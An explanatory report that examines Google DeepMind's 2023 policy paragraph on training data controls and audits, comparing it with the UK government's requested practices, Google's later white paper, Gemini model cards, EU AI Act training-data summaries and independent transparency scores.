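# Google DeepMind's 2023 AI Safety Summit policy on training data controls and audits

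## What the UK government asked for and what Google DeepMind wrote

Google DeepMind's 2023 policy on training data controls is a paragraph of about 200 words describing how the company, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, decides which data its teams may use to train AI models. Google DeepMind (2023) published it on 27 October 2023 under the heading "Data Input Controls and Audit", in a long document on its approach to AI safety. The UK government had asked for that document ahead of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The paragraph contains no promises, so the main question is whether its description was accurate in 2023 and has stayed accurate since.

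### The request

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked the leading developers of frontier AI to set out their safety policies in nine areas, from testing models for dangerous abilities to guarding them against theft. The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers on 27 October, and Inflection, a smaller company, joined the list late. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of the same day, gave the aims as transparency and the sharing of good practice. Google DeepMind's introduction mentions seven areas, but its headings cover all nine of the government's.

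The UK government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that day. This reference paper is a menu of nine processes, each with several practices, which officials compiled from the work of companies, universities and civil society. They said it was not mandatory policy and warned that some of the ideas might prove infeasible or undesirable. The companies had seen the paper before it came out, but it is unclear how early. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) says Anthropic had already given its answers in a letter dated 5 October, so some of the companies' replies may be older than the final menu.

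Six of the nine processes repeated commitments that leading companies, including Google, had made to the White House in July 2023. "Data input controls and audits" was one of two that the government added because it thought risk management would probably require more than those commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the White House commitments down into 30 checkable items, such as outside testing, watermarks and limits on staff access to model weights. None of these items covers the choice of training data, so Google DeepMind was not reporting progress on an earlier pledge when it wrote about this subject.

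### Training data and the four practices

A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. That text strongly affects the information the model can provide and how it behaves. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer uses very large general datasets. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller, specialised datasets. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. The government noted that these smaller datasets have an outsized influence on behaviour, and wanted developers to check them as well.

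It had several concerns about bad data. Biased or inaccurate data can make a model work less well, and work worse for some groups of people than for others. Personal data can leak, because users can sometimes prompt a model into repeating parts of its training data. Text about weapons manufacture can make a model more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Knowing what is in the dataset also helps developers predict what a model will be able to do, because before training there is no behaviour to test and there are few other clues.

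The government grouped its advice into four practices. Responsible collection means that, before gathering any data, a developer works out its legal basis for using the data, including copyright, and considers whether less data would be enough.

Auditing data before training means checking what a dataset contains, where the data came from, how it was obtained and under what licence. Automatic classifiers can do most of this at scale, with people verifying the results. The government listed five things to look for: information that might enhance dangerous capabilities, private or sensitive information, bias, harmful content such as child sexual abuse material, and misinformation. It advised developers to document their findings and to bring in outside specialists, since a passage that would help someone make a biological weapon may look innocent to anyone but a biosecurity expert.

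Mitigation after audit means acting on what an audit finds. A developer can remove the offending data, add data where a group or subject is missing, or use harmful examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. External scrutiny means letting independent parties audit the data and telling users, regulators and others about the results. Training data is valuable intellectual property, so the government suggested ways to protect it, such as giving auditors a synthetic version without the sensitive material.

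### The paragraph, claim by claim

Google DeepMind began its answer by saying it has "data governance processes at every stage of the AI lifecycle", which is too general to check. The rest of the answer contains seven claims.

1. Google DeepMind trains its foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models, on four kinds of data: publicly available sources, open-source curated datasets, proprietary data, and data licensed from third parties. The company gave no proportions and named no dataset. "Publicly available" means that anyone can reach the material, which is a different thing from the owner's permission to train on it. "Proprietary data" is just as elastic, and the company did not explain whether it includes what people write in Google's own products.

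2. A team that wants to use data for research, including the pre-training and fine-tuning of frontier models, submits a data ingestion request to a dedicated data team. The word "research" leaves it unclear whether product teams elsewhere in Google go through the same gate when they adapt a model.

3. The request starts a review of the data's origins, content and licence, with input from research, ethics, security, commercial and legal teams. Google DeepMind did not explain which of these teams can block a request, or what happens when they disagree.

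4. The review also ensures that the collection of the data was in accordance with Google's AI Principles. These date from 2018 and consist of seven objectives and four kinds of technology that Google will not pursue. The objectives on privacy and on unfair bias have an obvious bearing on data. As Google DeepMind listed them in its document, none mentions copyright or the copying of websites, so it is hard to tell what sort of dataset would fail this check.

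5. After the review, the company may modify the data before using it. Its one example is filtering, the removal of items from a dataset, to comply with the law.

6. If the reviewers approve, the data team brings the data in, catalogues it and stores it. The same team controls who has access and whether others inside the company may share it.

7. Internal teams document the review, the assessment and any mitigations they required.

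### Measured against the government's practices

The claims partly match the government's advice on responsible collection. Lawyers take part in the review, which covers the licence, and this addresses the government's concern about legal basis and copyright. But the government wanted developers to consider these issues before collecting any data, and the check in claim 4 applies to data that has already been collected. Google DeepMind did not mention collecting less data or Google-Extended, the opt-out that lets a website refuse the use of its content to improve Google's AI products. Google had announced that opt-out only a month earlier in *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023).

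Claim 3 is the closest thing in the paragraph to an audit. Reviewers check the data's provenance, meaning its origins and licence, as well as its content, but Google DeepMind does not specify what they look for in the content. The paragraph includes none of the government's five items and no mention of classifiers, sampling or outside specialists. Ethics and security staff may well search for all five items, but readers cannot tell.

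The gap between the government's request and Google DeepMind's answer is widest on dangerous capabilities. On a companion page that lists the companies' answers, the UK Government defined data input controls entirely by their ability to "identify and remove training data likely to increase the dangerous capabilities" of frontier systems. Google DeepMind's only example of filtering (claim 5) is for legal compliance. A legal filter is useful because it should remove child sexual abuse material and some personal data, but it would leave in a lawfully published virology paper, even one that could help an attacker. The company did take dangerous capabilities seriously elsewhere in its document, where it described tests under development for biosecurity, cybersecurity, manipulation and self-replication, but those tests examine what a model can do after it has been trained.

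Later experiments give some idea of how much this omission matters. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They removed every pre-training document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the total. The filtered models did far worse on tests of knowledge about biological threats and as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could resist. An efficient version of the filter, in which a small classifier rechecks the documents that the keyword list catches, used less than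 1% as much computation as training.

Resistance to further training matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. For a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, the more relevant finding is that a model largely fails to learn what its developer leaves out of the training data. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and that cost, errors and damage to data quality make it difficult on very large datasets.

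Developers have nonetheless adopted data filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of its training data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes basic filtering as part of the safety work of most frontier laboratories. To improve on filtering, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the training data of a model with a billion weights and also trained the model actively against such text. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The measure the government had in mind in 2023 was therefore workable, at least in part, but Google DeepMind did not make clear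 in its paragraph whether it was using it.

The paragraph describes no external scrutiny. The teams in claim 3 and the records in claim 7 are all internal. Google DeepMind offered no outside audit, no published results and no figures, such as how many requests the data team receives or refuses. Elsewhere in the document, it mentioned giving selected outside researchers access to one of its leading models and took credit for Google's part in creating data sheets, a standard form for documenting a dataset. It did not commit to publishing a data sheet for the training data of its own frontier models.

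Other companies' answers also had gaps. Under the same heading, OpenAI named the material it filters out (hate speech, adult content, spam, and sites that mainly aggregate personal information) and explained how website owners could block its crawler. Meta (2023) reported that it trained its Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens of public data and fine-tuned it on over a million new human-annotated examples. Microsoft (2023) wrote mostly about internal standards and the handling of customers' data. None of the three mentioned filtering for dangerous capabilities either. Google DeepMind gave the clearest account of who examines a dataset and in what order, but said less than OpenAI or Meta about what the examination removes.

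### A description and a commitment

In its introduction, Google DeepMind distinguished processes "already embedded across our entire organisation" from practices it was still building or exploring. The data paragraph is entirely in the present tense and reads as a description of established processes.

Google DeepMind's paragraph describes its practice without committing to continue it, which affects what anyone can hold the company to. The description could be false when published or go out of date later, but the company could not break it as it could a commitment. If Google DeepMind had dissolved its data team in 2024, it would have broken no promise, although anyone still relying on the paragraph would have been misled. Ministers did not claim that the documents did more than this. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, describes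 them as formalising the companies' "own position" so that the public could scrutinise it.

Whether Google DeepMind "followed" its 2023 policy therefore depends on whether the procedure existed as described in October 2023 and whether the company kept using it for later models. Neither is easy to establish from outside. The requests, reviews, catalogues and records of claims 2, 3, 6 and 7 stay within the company. Claim 1 is easier to check, because the sources of training data sometimes become known. But if a training set turned out to contain a book that Google had no licence to use, the reviewers may have examined and approved it, perhaps because they thought the law allowed its use, or the book may never have reached them. Only the second would contradict the paragraph, and the book's presence alone would not show which had happened.

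Wang and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly documented, and the average score was 53%. They warned that a company might meet a commitment without publishing evidence of it, so a low score did not prove a breach. They partly blamed the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. They recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show its completion. Google DeepMind's paragraph includes neither, which is unsurprising because nobody had asked for a commitment.

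### Early assessments

Within days of publication, 15 researchers compared the companies' documents with the government's menu. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published the results as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. They counted 42 practices in the menu and gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for perhaps meeting it and 0 for failing. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

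The reviewers singled out the data ingestion request in Google DeepMind's document as notable and novel. They paraphrased it as a rule that teams "must" submit one, though the company had written only that teams submit one. Anthropic lost most of its points in the data category because it seemed to have read the government's question as being about its users' data and so left out its training datasets. No company met the practice on external scrutiny.

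The 75% score is weak evidence about Google DeepMind's data controls. Only four of the 42 practices concern training data, so a company with no points for them could still have reached 90%. More importantly, the reviewers scored texts and did not examine what companies did. Anthropic, for example, lost points over a misread question, regardless of how it handled its data. A well-written answer could also have earned points for a procedure that staff ignored.

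Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, doubted that data input controls deserved much attention. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he called them fine but "pretty minor", and did not expect them to matter for long. The government had conceded something similar when it warned that a model may work out information its developer excluded. The filtering experiments suggest that Soares was too dismissive about models of the present kind, though the models tested were far smaller than any frontier system. His other complaint, that what matters is how companies behave and what results, is harder to answer. He wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk so that nobody had to take a company's word.

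Soares had at first ranked Google DeepMind's document below Microsoft's, describing it as a set of "low-content corporate platitudes". Matthew Gray, who contributed to the same article and had read the answers more closely, thought it was as good as Microsoft's or better in all nine areas, and persuaded Soares to move it up a little. But Gray did not put much weight on such rankings. He argued that a written policy offers little to evaluate unless the company disputes the question or gives a plainly foolish answer, and that a meaningful judgement would probably require the companies' track records and other statements.

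## Google's later voluntary accounts of its data controls

Most of what the public knows about Google's handling of training data still comes from Google. Since October 2023, the company has published a white paper on its internal data systems, a report to the G7 and a series of documents about its Gemini models. An account from 2022 describes a review that DeepMind was running before the UK government asked about one.

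### A review that predates the policy

By November 2022, DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, had introduced a review for the labels and ratings that paid workers produce as training data. It developed the process with Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups.

Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes the procedure. A research team fills in an application form, and staff decide whether the people involved are research participants or workers doing a labelling job. Studies with research participants go to an ethics board. For labelling jobs, representatives of five teams (responsible development, ethics research, legal, security and data solutions) compare the plan with two pages of guidelines. If the plan departs from the guidelines, the research team must give a strong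 justification or change it. Without exception, workers must earn a living wage and have a clear way to contact the researchers about problems.

This closely resembles the 2023 data ingestion request, which involved a form, reviewers from several departments and required changes. The resemblance makes it more likely that the 2023 paragraph described a real procedure. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022), DeepMind's own account, also mentions a "dedicated human data review process" that handled projects case by case.

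The case study is fairly frank about difficulties. Some researchers worried about the cost and the extra time. Some labelling platforms disclosed only a worker's country, so DeepMind could not always work out the local living wage. Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* acknowledged that it was hard to assess the effect on workers so soon. However, DeepMind's staff were part of the project team, so this was not an outside audit. The guidelines concern pay and working conditions, not where web text comes from or whether it is dangerous.

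### The systems in the 2025 white paper

*Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, by Novak, Deutscher and other Google employees, gave a much more technical account. Google dates the paper to September 2025 in *Latest Insights*, a list of its security publications. Most of the paper advises organisations in general, and the rest describes what Google has built.

The system starts with attributes, which are machine-readable labels. They can record the data's source, the date Google acquired it, its licence and any consent given. Engineers can attach them to a whole dataset, a single record or one field within it. Engineers write some labels by hand, and a machine-learning tool suggests others for them to approve. Everyone needs to use the same vocabulary, because a rule about "postal codes" may miss data labelled "ZIP".

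Whenever a program reads, writes or deletes stored data, an automatic sensor logs the program, the storage location and the action. These logs do not show why the program ran, so some programs also record their purpose, for example that they have anonymised a particular dataset. Google combines both kinds of record into the lineage, which shows how data was processed and which models were trained on it.

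Before a training job starts, the training system must declare all its inputs and outputs. A program called a policy engine checks the labels on those datasets against Google's rules, often hundreds of them, and decides whether the job may go ahead. Novak and colleagues prefer to catch problems at this stage because training a large model is expensive, and a developer who discovers halfway through that much of the data is unusable has wasted a lot of computing time.

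A second check happens while the job runs. The engine looks at the labels of individual records and skips any that the rules forbid, such as one without the required consent. Google also has a lineage check, which uses a dataset's history to determine whether it has been approved or changed as required.

One such change is removing personal identifiers. Google's tool for this, Cloud DLP, recognises more than 190 types of sensitive information in text and can delete, replace or mask it. Using the tool takes some human judgement, because some names, such as George Washington's, are harmless and the tool may miss other personal details. Google has also built software for differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting how much any one person's data can affect a model.

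Human experts in privacy, security, safety and compliance also review every user-facing product before launch, but this review covers the product and takes place after training.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the settings. A team wants to fine-tune a model on 100 records, under a rule that people must have consented. Labels confirm consent for 92 records. The other 8 have no consent label, and two of them come from people who refused.

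- If the rule allows missing labels ("failing open"), the model trains on all 100 records, including the 2 it should not have.
- If the rule blocks records with missing labels ("failing closed"), the model trains on 92 and loses 6 that it could have used.
- If the engine checks only one label for the whole dataset, and someone has marked the dataset as consented, the model trains on all 100 under either rule. The engine never sees the 8 gaps.

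Novak and colleagues advise blocking data that lacks a label needed for legal compliance, but accept default values for some other missing labels. They do not disclose how Google handles either case.

They consider checks on whole datasets workable for pre-training, where few researchers use a small number of very large datasets. Checks on single records are important for fine-tuning, where many researchers mix examples from different places. This division makes sense as a way to save effort, but it is in tension with their advice to rely on a single label only when a dataset comes from one source and has uniform properties. A web crawl contains many kinds of content from millions of owners, so one label cannot record which pages contain someone's medical history or which came from a pirate site.

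The policy engines can also miss problems in the data at any level of detail, because they check only its labels. Instructions for making a nerve agent would pass if the labels showed an acceptable source and licence, unless a person or a classifier had already marked the text as dangerous. Novak and colleagues discuss privacy, memorisation and compliance, but not hazardous knowledge.

### What the white paper adds to the 2023 claims

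The white paper supports the 2023 claims about cataloguing data, controlling access to it and documenting its use. The lineage check, which includes a review of datasets before training, most closely resembles the 2023 review. But Novak and colleagues don't mention a data ingestion request or a dedicated data team. They also don't mention Gemini, and they say Google "may" use different controls at different steps, so it is unclear which controls applied to any particular model.

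Still, Google's staff described compatible systems in 2022, 2023 and 2025, for different audiences and in increasing detail. This is good evidence that the systems exist in some form.

These accounts are much weaker evidence that the systems make a difference. Google did not report in any of them how many datasets its reviewers had rejected, how many training jobs the policy engines had blocked or how many records the filters had dropped. A review that approved every request would fit the descriptions just as well. Google could probably produce at least some of these figures, because its review tools track approvals and its sensors log how data is used.

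### What Google reports filtering out

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published on 18 April 2025, answers a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. Google wrote that it applies safety filtering to the pre-training data of frontier models "for our strictest policies". It has policies against several kinds of harmful output but did not say which are the strictest. The wording suggests that text breaking the milder policies can stay in the training data.

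Google also tags some of the data, for example with a classifier's toxicity rating. The model still learns from the toxic text but also learns to distinguish it from the rest, which can make later safety training easier. These answers go beyond the 2023 paragraph, where the only example of filtering was for legal compliance.

The documents that accompany Gemini models can also be compared with the policy. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) described the data for the first version in December 2023, about six weeks after the policy appeared. Later descriptions are in model cards, which are short documents about a model's training, tests and limits. Examples include *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Google DeepMind, 2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

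| Model | Sources named | Filtering named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Web documents, books, code, images, audio, video | "High-risk content", low-quality data |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 2025) | Publicly available web documents, code, images, audio, video; instruction, preference and tool-use data for later training | Duplicates, safety filtering, quality filtering |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Similar types, plus downloadable datasets, crawled data, licensed data, user data, Google's business and workforce data, synthetic data | As for 2.5 Pro, plus websites' crawling instructions and pornographic, violent or illegal child abuse material |

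None of the three descriptions gives the dataset's size, the share from each source, or how much data Google removed. Meta had at least published a token count for Llama 2 in 2023.

The Gemini 3 Pro card lists data from users of Google's products, including their interactions with the model, subject to Google's terms and to user controls "where appropriate". The 2023 paragraph left open whether Google used such data. The 2023 list of four kinds of data also did not include synthetic data, which other AI models generate. Google stopped naming books as a source after Gemini 1.0, but it may still be using them, since "text" and "licensed data" could both include books.

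Google DeepMind's cards for related models add little. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) lists one distinctive dataset, a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states in its training data entry that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The company has kept publishing cards, and its index, *Model cards*, includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026.

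Novak and colleagues justify the lack of detail by arguing that a model's developers need to know which videos they trained it on, while its users may need to know only that the training data included videos. On this view, a card is a deliberately simplified summary of records that the company holds in full.

### Hazardous knowledge

The UK government had asked mainly about data that could give a model dangerous capabilities. In the descriptions above, Google does not report removing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material before training. The terms "high-risk content" and "safety filtering" are broad enough to include such material, so Google may be removing some without saying so.

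According to the Gemini 3 Pro card, the model gave "accurate and occasionally actionable information" in tests about these weapons, but generally not enough to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. If Google did filter out such material, the model still learned a fair amount about the weapons, possibly from ordinary science, which no reasonable filter would remove.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's main policy on severe risks from its models. Version 3.1, from April 2026, describes two types of protection. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering a model's weights, and deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring, stop people from misusing the model. The framework mentions checking training data for signs of tampering, but its examples do not include filtering out hazardous knowledge.

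The framework's design partly explains why it omits pre-training data filtering. Google DeepMind tests a model, estimates how close it is to a dangerous level of capability, and then chooses protections, but a developer has to filter pre-training data before there is a model to test. The company may still filter its pre-training data, because the framework's lists are only examples and the company writes that it also applies protections during training.

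The resistance to further training that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models would be most useful for Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights. They also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. This weakness is more serious for Gemini, since Gemini 3 Pro accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. Google also uses its search tools to supply models with facts, so a model could retrieve a paper that its developers had removed from the training data. Google would therefore still need its deployment measures, but filtering could make it harder for someone who got past them to get help from the model.

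### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this appeared to violate the company's promises. Google had agreed at the White House in 2023 that reports on its models should cover safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial tests. It had also accepted a voluntary G7 code that called for public reporting on what advanced systems can and cannot do.

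The card appeared three weeks after the model and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". The company promised a more detailed technical report with the final version and planned to publish one per model family.

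Whether Google broke its word depends partly on whether a public preview counts as a release. Bankston's complaint is strong either way, because people could already use the model, and calling it a preview did not reduce any harm it might cause. But the dispute was about safety tests. The promises Fortune quoted do not require a company to describe its training data, so Google could have kept them with a prompt and thorough report that said almost nothing about the data.

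Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card sooner, in the same month as the model. It wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones, including about the training dataset. Voluntary reporting can evidently improve, but in both cases Google decided when to publish and how much to include.

### New principles and a team on the move

Two later changes affect how to read the 2023 paragraph. First, in February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles that the data review was supposed to apply. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) explains the update as a response to the company's latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

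The 2018 objectives, as Google DeepMind listed them in its policy, did not mention copyright. In its G7 report of April 2025, Google cited the principles as the source of its commitments on respect for intellectual property rights, privacy and unfair bias. A reviewer who checks a dataset against the current principles therefore has a clearer reason to ask about copyright than a reviewer had in 2023. It is uncertain whether reviewers now reject anything they would previously have approved. The progress report describes a Google DeepMind forum that approves model releases, but a review at that point is too late to keep a dataset out of training.

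The second change concerns staff. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move in early September from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

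There is no public evidence that this team reviewed datasets as well as assessing models. However, the 2023 review relied on ethics and security staff, and DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team helped review human-labelled data in 2022. If any of the people who moved also review datasets, they now do so from a department with a stake in Google's relations with governments.

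## Disclosures required by law and independent scores of them

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including Google, to publish a summary of their training data. A California law has imposed a similar duty since January 2026. Both laws mainly concern the sources of data, which Google DeepMind described in claim 1 of its 2023 paragraph.

### The EU rule

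Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to a recital of the Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while letting companies keep their trade secrets.

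The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. A developer must cover all stages of training and provide:

- the types of data, with one of three size ranges for each type
- the name of every large public dataset, "large" meaning over 3% of all the public datasets of that type, such as text or images
- the internet domains that supplied the most crawled content (the top 10% of all domains crawled)
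- a description of any user data, synthetic data and other sources
- its measures for respecting copyright opt-outs and removing illegal content

For data licensed from rights holders, a developer needs to disclose only whether it has such deals and what types of data they cover. It does not have to reveal the mix of sources or list individual works.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market, so Google does not yet have to publish one for the Gemini models released closest to the 2023 paragraph. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

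### Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro

According to the Commission's notice, a summary is due by the time a model goes on the EU market. Gemini 3 Pro went on the market in November 2025. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months later and a month before enforcement began.

Google's public summary of training content is marked version 1, and outside searches found no earlier version. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a very brief description in the model card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) described an unsuccessful search for a summary in January. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*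 still counted Google among the companies without one.

| Field | Google's answer | Compared with the 2023 paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data | Text including code, images, audio, video | Adds detail |
| Public datasets | Material from educational, government, legal and research sectors; no dataset named | Confirms "open-source curated datasets" |
| Licensed data | No licensor named, and the form does not require one | Adds nothing to "licensed from third parties" |
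| Other private datasets | Educational materials, scientific reasoning, mathematics; none publicly known | Adds subjects |
| Crawled websites | The same four sectors; a link to Google's crawlers; no domain named | Confirms "publicly available sources" |
| User data | Data from Google's products, such as chats with Gemini Apps | Clarifies "proprietary data" |
| Synthetic data | Generated with Gemini 3 models and possibly internal ones | Adds a source missing in 2023 |
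| Other sources | Data from Google's business operations and workforce | Fits "proprietary data" |
| Copyright opt-outs | Google follows robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, and offers Google-Extended | Adds measures not mentioned in 2023 |
| Illegal content | Safety filtering, which "may involve" removing pornographic, violent or illegal child abuse material | Consistent with filtering for legal compliance |

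The summary is consistent with the 2023 list of sources. Its most useful addition is about users' data, but the Gemini 3 Pro model card had already mentioned this, and much of the summary repeats the card's wording.

Several answers fall short of the form's instructions. Google could omit the names of its public datasets only if none passed the 3% threshold, and it did not claim that none did. It also named no crawled domains. The Commission's notice is a little confusing on this point, since it describes the domain list as a summary in "narrative form" while the form itself requires the top 10% of names. Even a narrative summary, though, should presumably name some domains.

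The size ranges would convey little even if every developer chose the right one. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2 would fall in the same range as a dataset four times as large.

Because one document covers a whole family of models, a reader also can't tell which models were trained on which data. Google wrote that it had used publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of that family, so it is hard to see how those models could have supplied its original training data. The statement probably refers to later models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

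The form also does not cover the UK government's main concern from 2023, which was data that could give a model dangerous capabilities. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, but Google could complete the whole form correctly without disclosing whether it filters out hazardous material that is legal.

### How outside researchers graded the summary

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries with the method that Blankvoort and colleagues published in February 2026, which divides the form into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects the check's importance. For example, if a section had only two checks, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer that met only the more important one would score 96%.

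The checks separately grade transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). Blankvoort and colleagues first tried the method on five documents, none of them Google's. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though it was unclear whether Microsoft had meant it as the required summary.

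By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. The lab's *Methodology* defines C+ as "adequate", with major limitations, and C as "marginal". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, so Google did slightly better than its closest competitors. The highest grades went mostly to small or open projects.

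Google's summary for its downloadable model Gemma 4 differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026). In August, the Gemma 4 summary scored 90% for transparency about data processing but 7% for transparency about public datasets, where Google had again named sectors instead of datasets.

The public datasets section nevertheless scored 100% for correctness. The evaluators have no access to the data, so they assume an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. A vague or even false answer can therefore earn full marks for correctness.

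The grades have other limits. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the method with rights holders or regulators. They also count optional fields as mandatory, so a developer can lose points for omitting something the law does not require. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, scored 87% for transparency partly because a developer that does no crawling and uses no customer data has less to explain. Still, Google lost many of its points for omitting information that the form plainly requires.

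The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to lack a required summary, 14 of them Google's. The figure of 14 is open to dispute because it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names as covered by its Gemini 3 Pro summary. That summary may also cover others of the 14, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, since Google introduced its list of family members with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. But the lab did not count any Gemini 4 model as missing a summary, although it had found none for those models and Google DeepMind had published a card for Gemini 4 Argon by October.

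### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives companies one point or none for each item of disclosure, whether or not any law requires it. In the December 2025 edition, the *Google Transparency Report* gave Google 5 of the 20 points for training data, based mainly on documents about Gemini 2.5.

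Google earned points for naming its crawlers and opt-out, telling users how it uses their data, disclosing the source and purpose of its synthetic data, and explaining why it processes data. It earned none on public datasets, licensed sources, data size, languages or subject areas. Some of the scoring was severe. Google listed several kinds of data but lost the point for acquisition methods partly because it wrote "for example", which left unclear whether the list was complete.

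Companies also earn a point in the index for naming an outside party with direct access to the training data. Google declined to give this information, citing security. This criterion was the closest in the index to the external scrutiny that the UK government had recommended two years earlier.

Scores from the 2023 and 2024 editions are not directly comparable. Stanford assessed earlier Google models in those years and has since changed the indicators, including those on how companies acquire data and use their customers' data. A rise or fall could come from the new indicators as easily as from a change at Google.

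EU law seems to have drawn a little more detail from Google than Stanford's voluntary request for its index did, although Google gave less than the EU form requires. Google refused to give Stanford any figure for the size of its data, while the EU form requires at least a range. Google also refused to tell Stanford which products supplied user data, but named Gemini Apps in its EU summary seven months later.

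### Enforcement in Europe and the law in California

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

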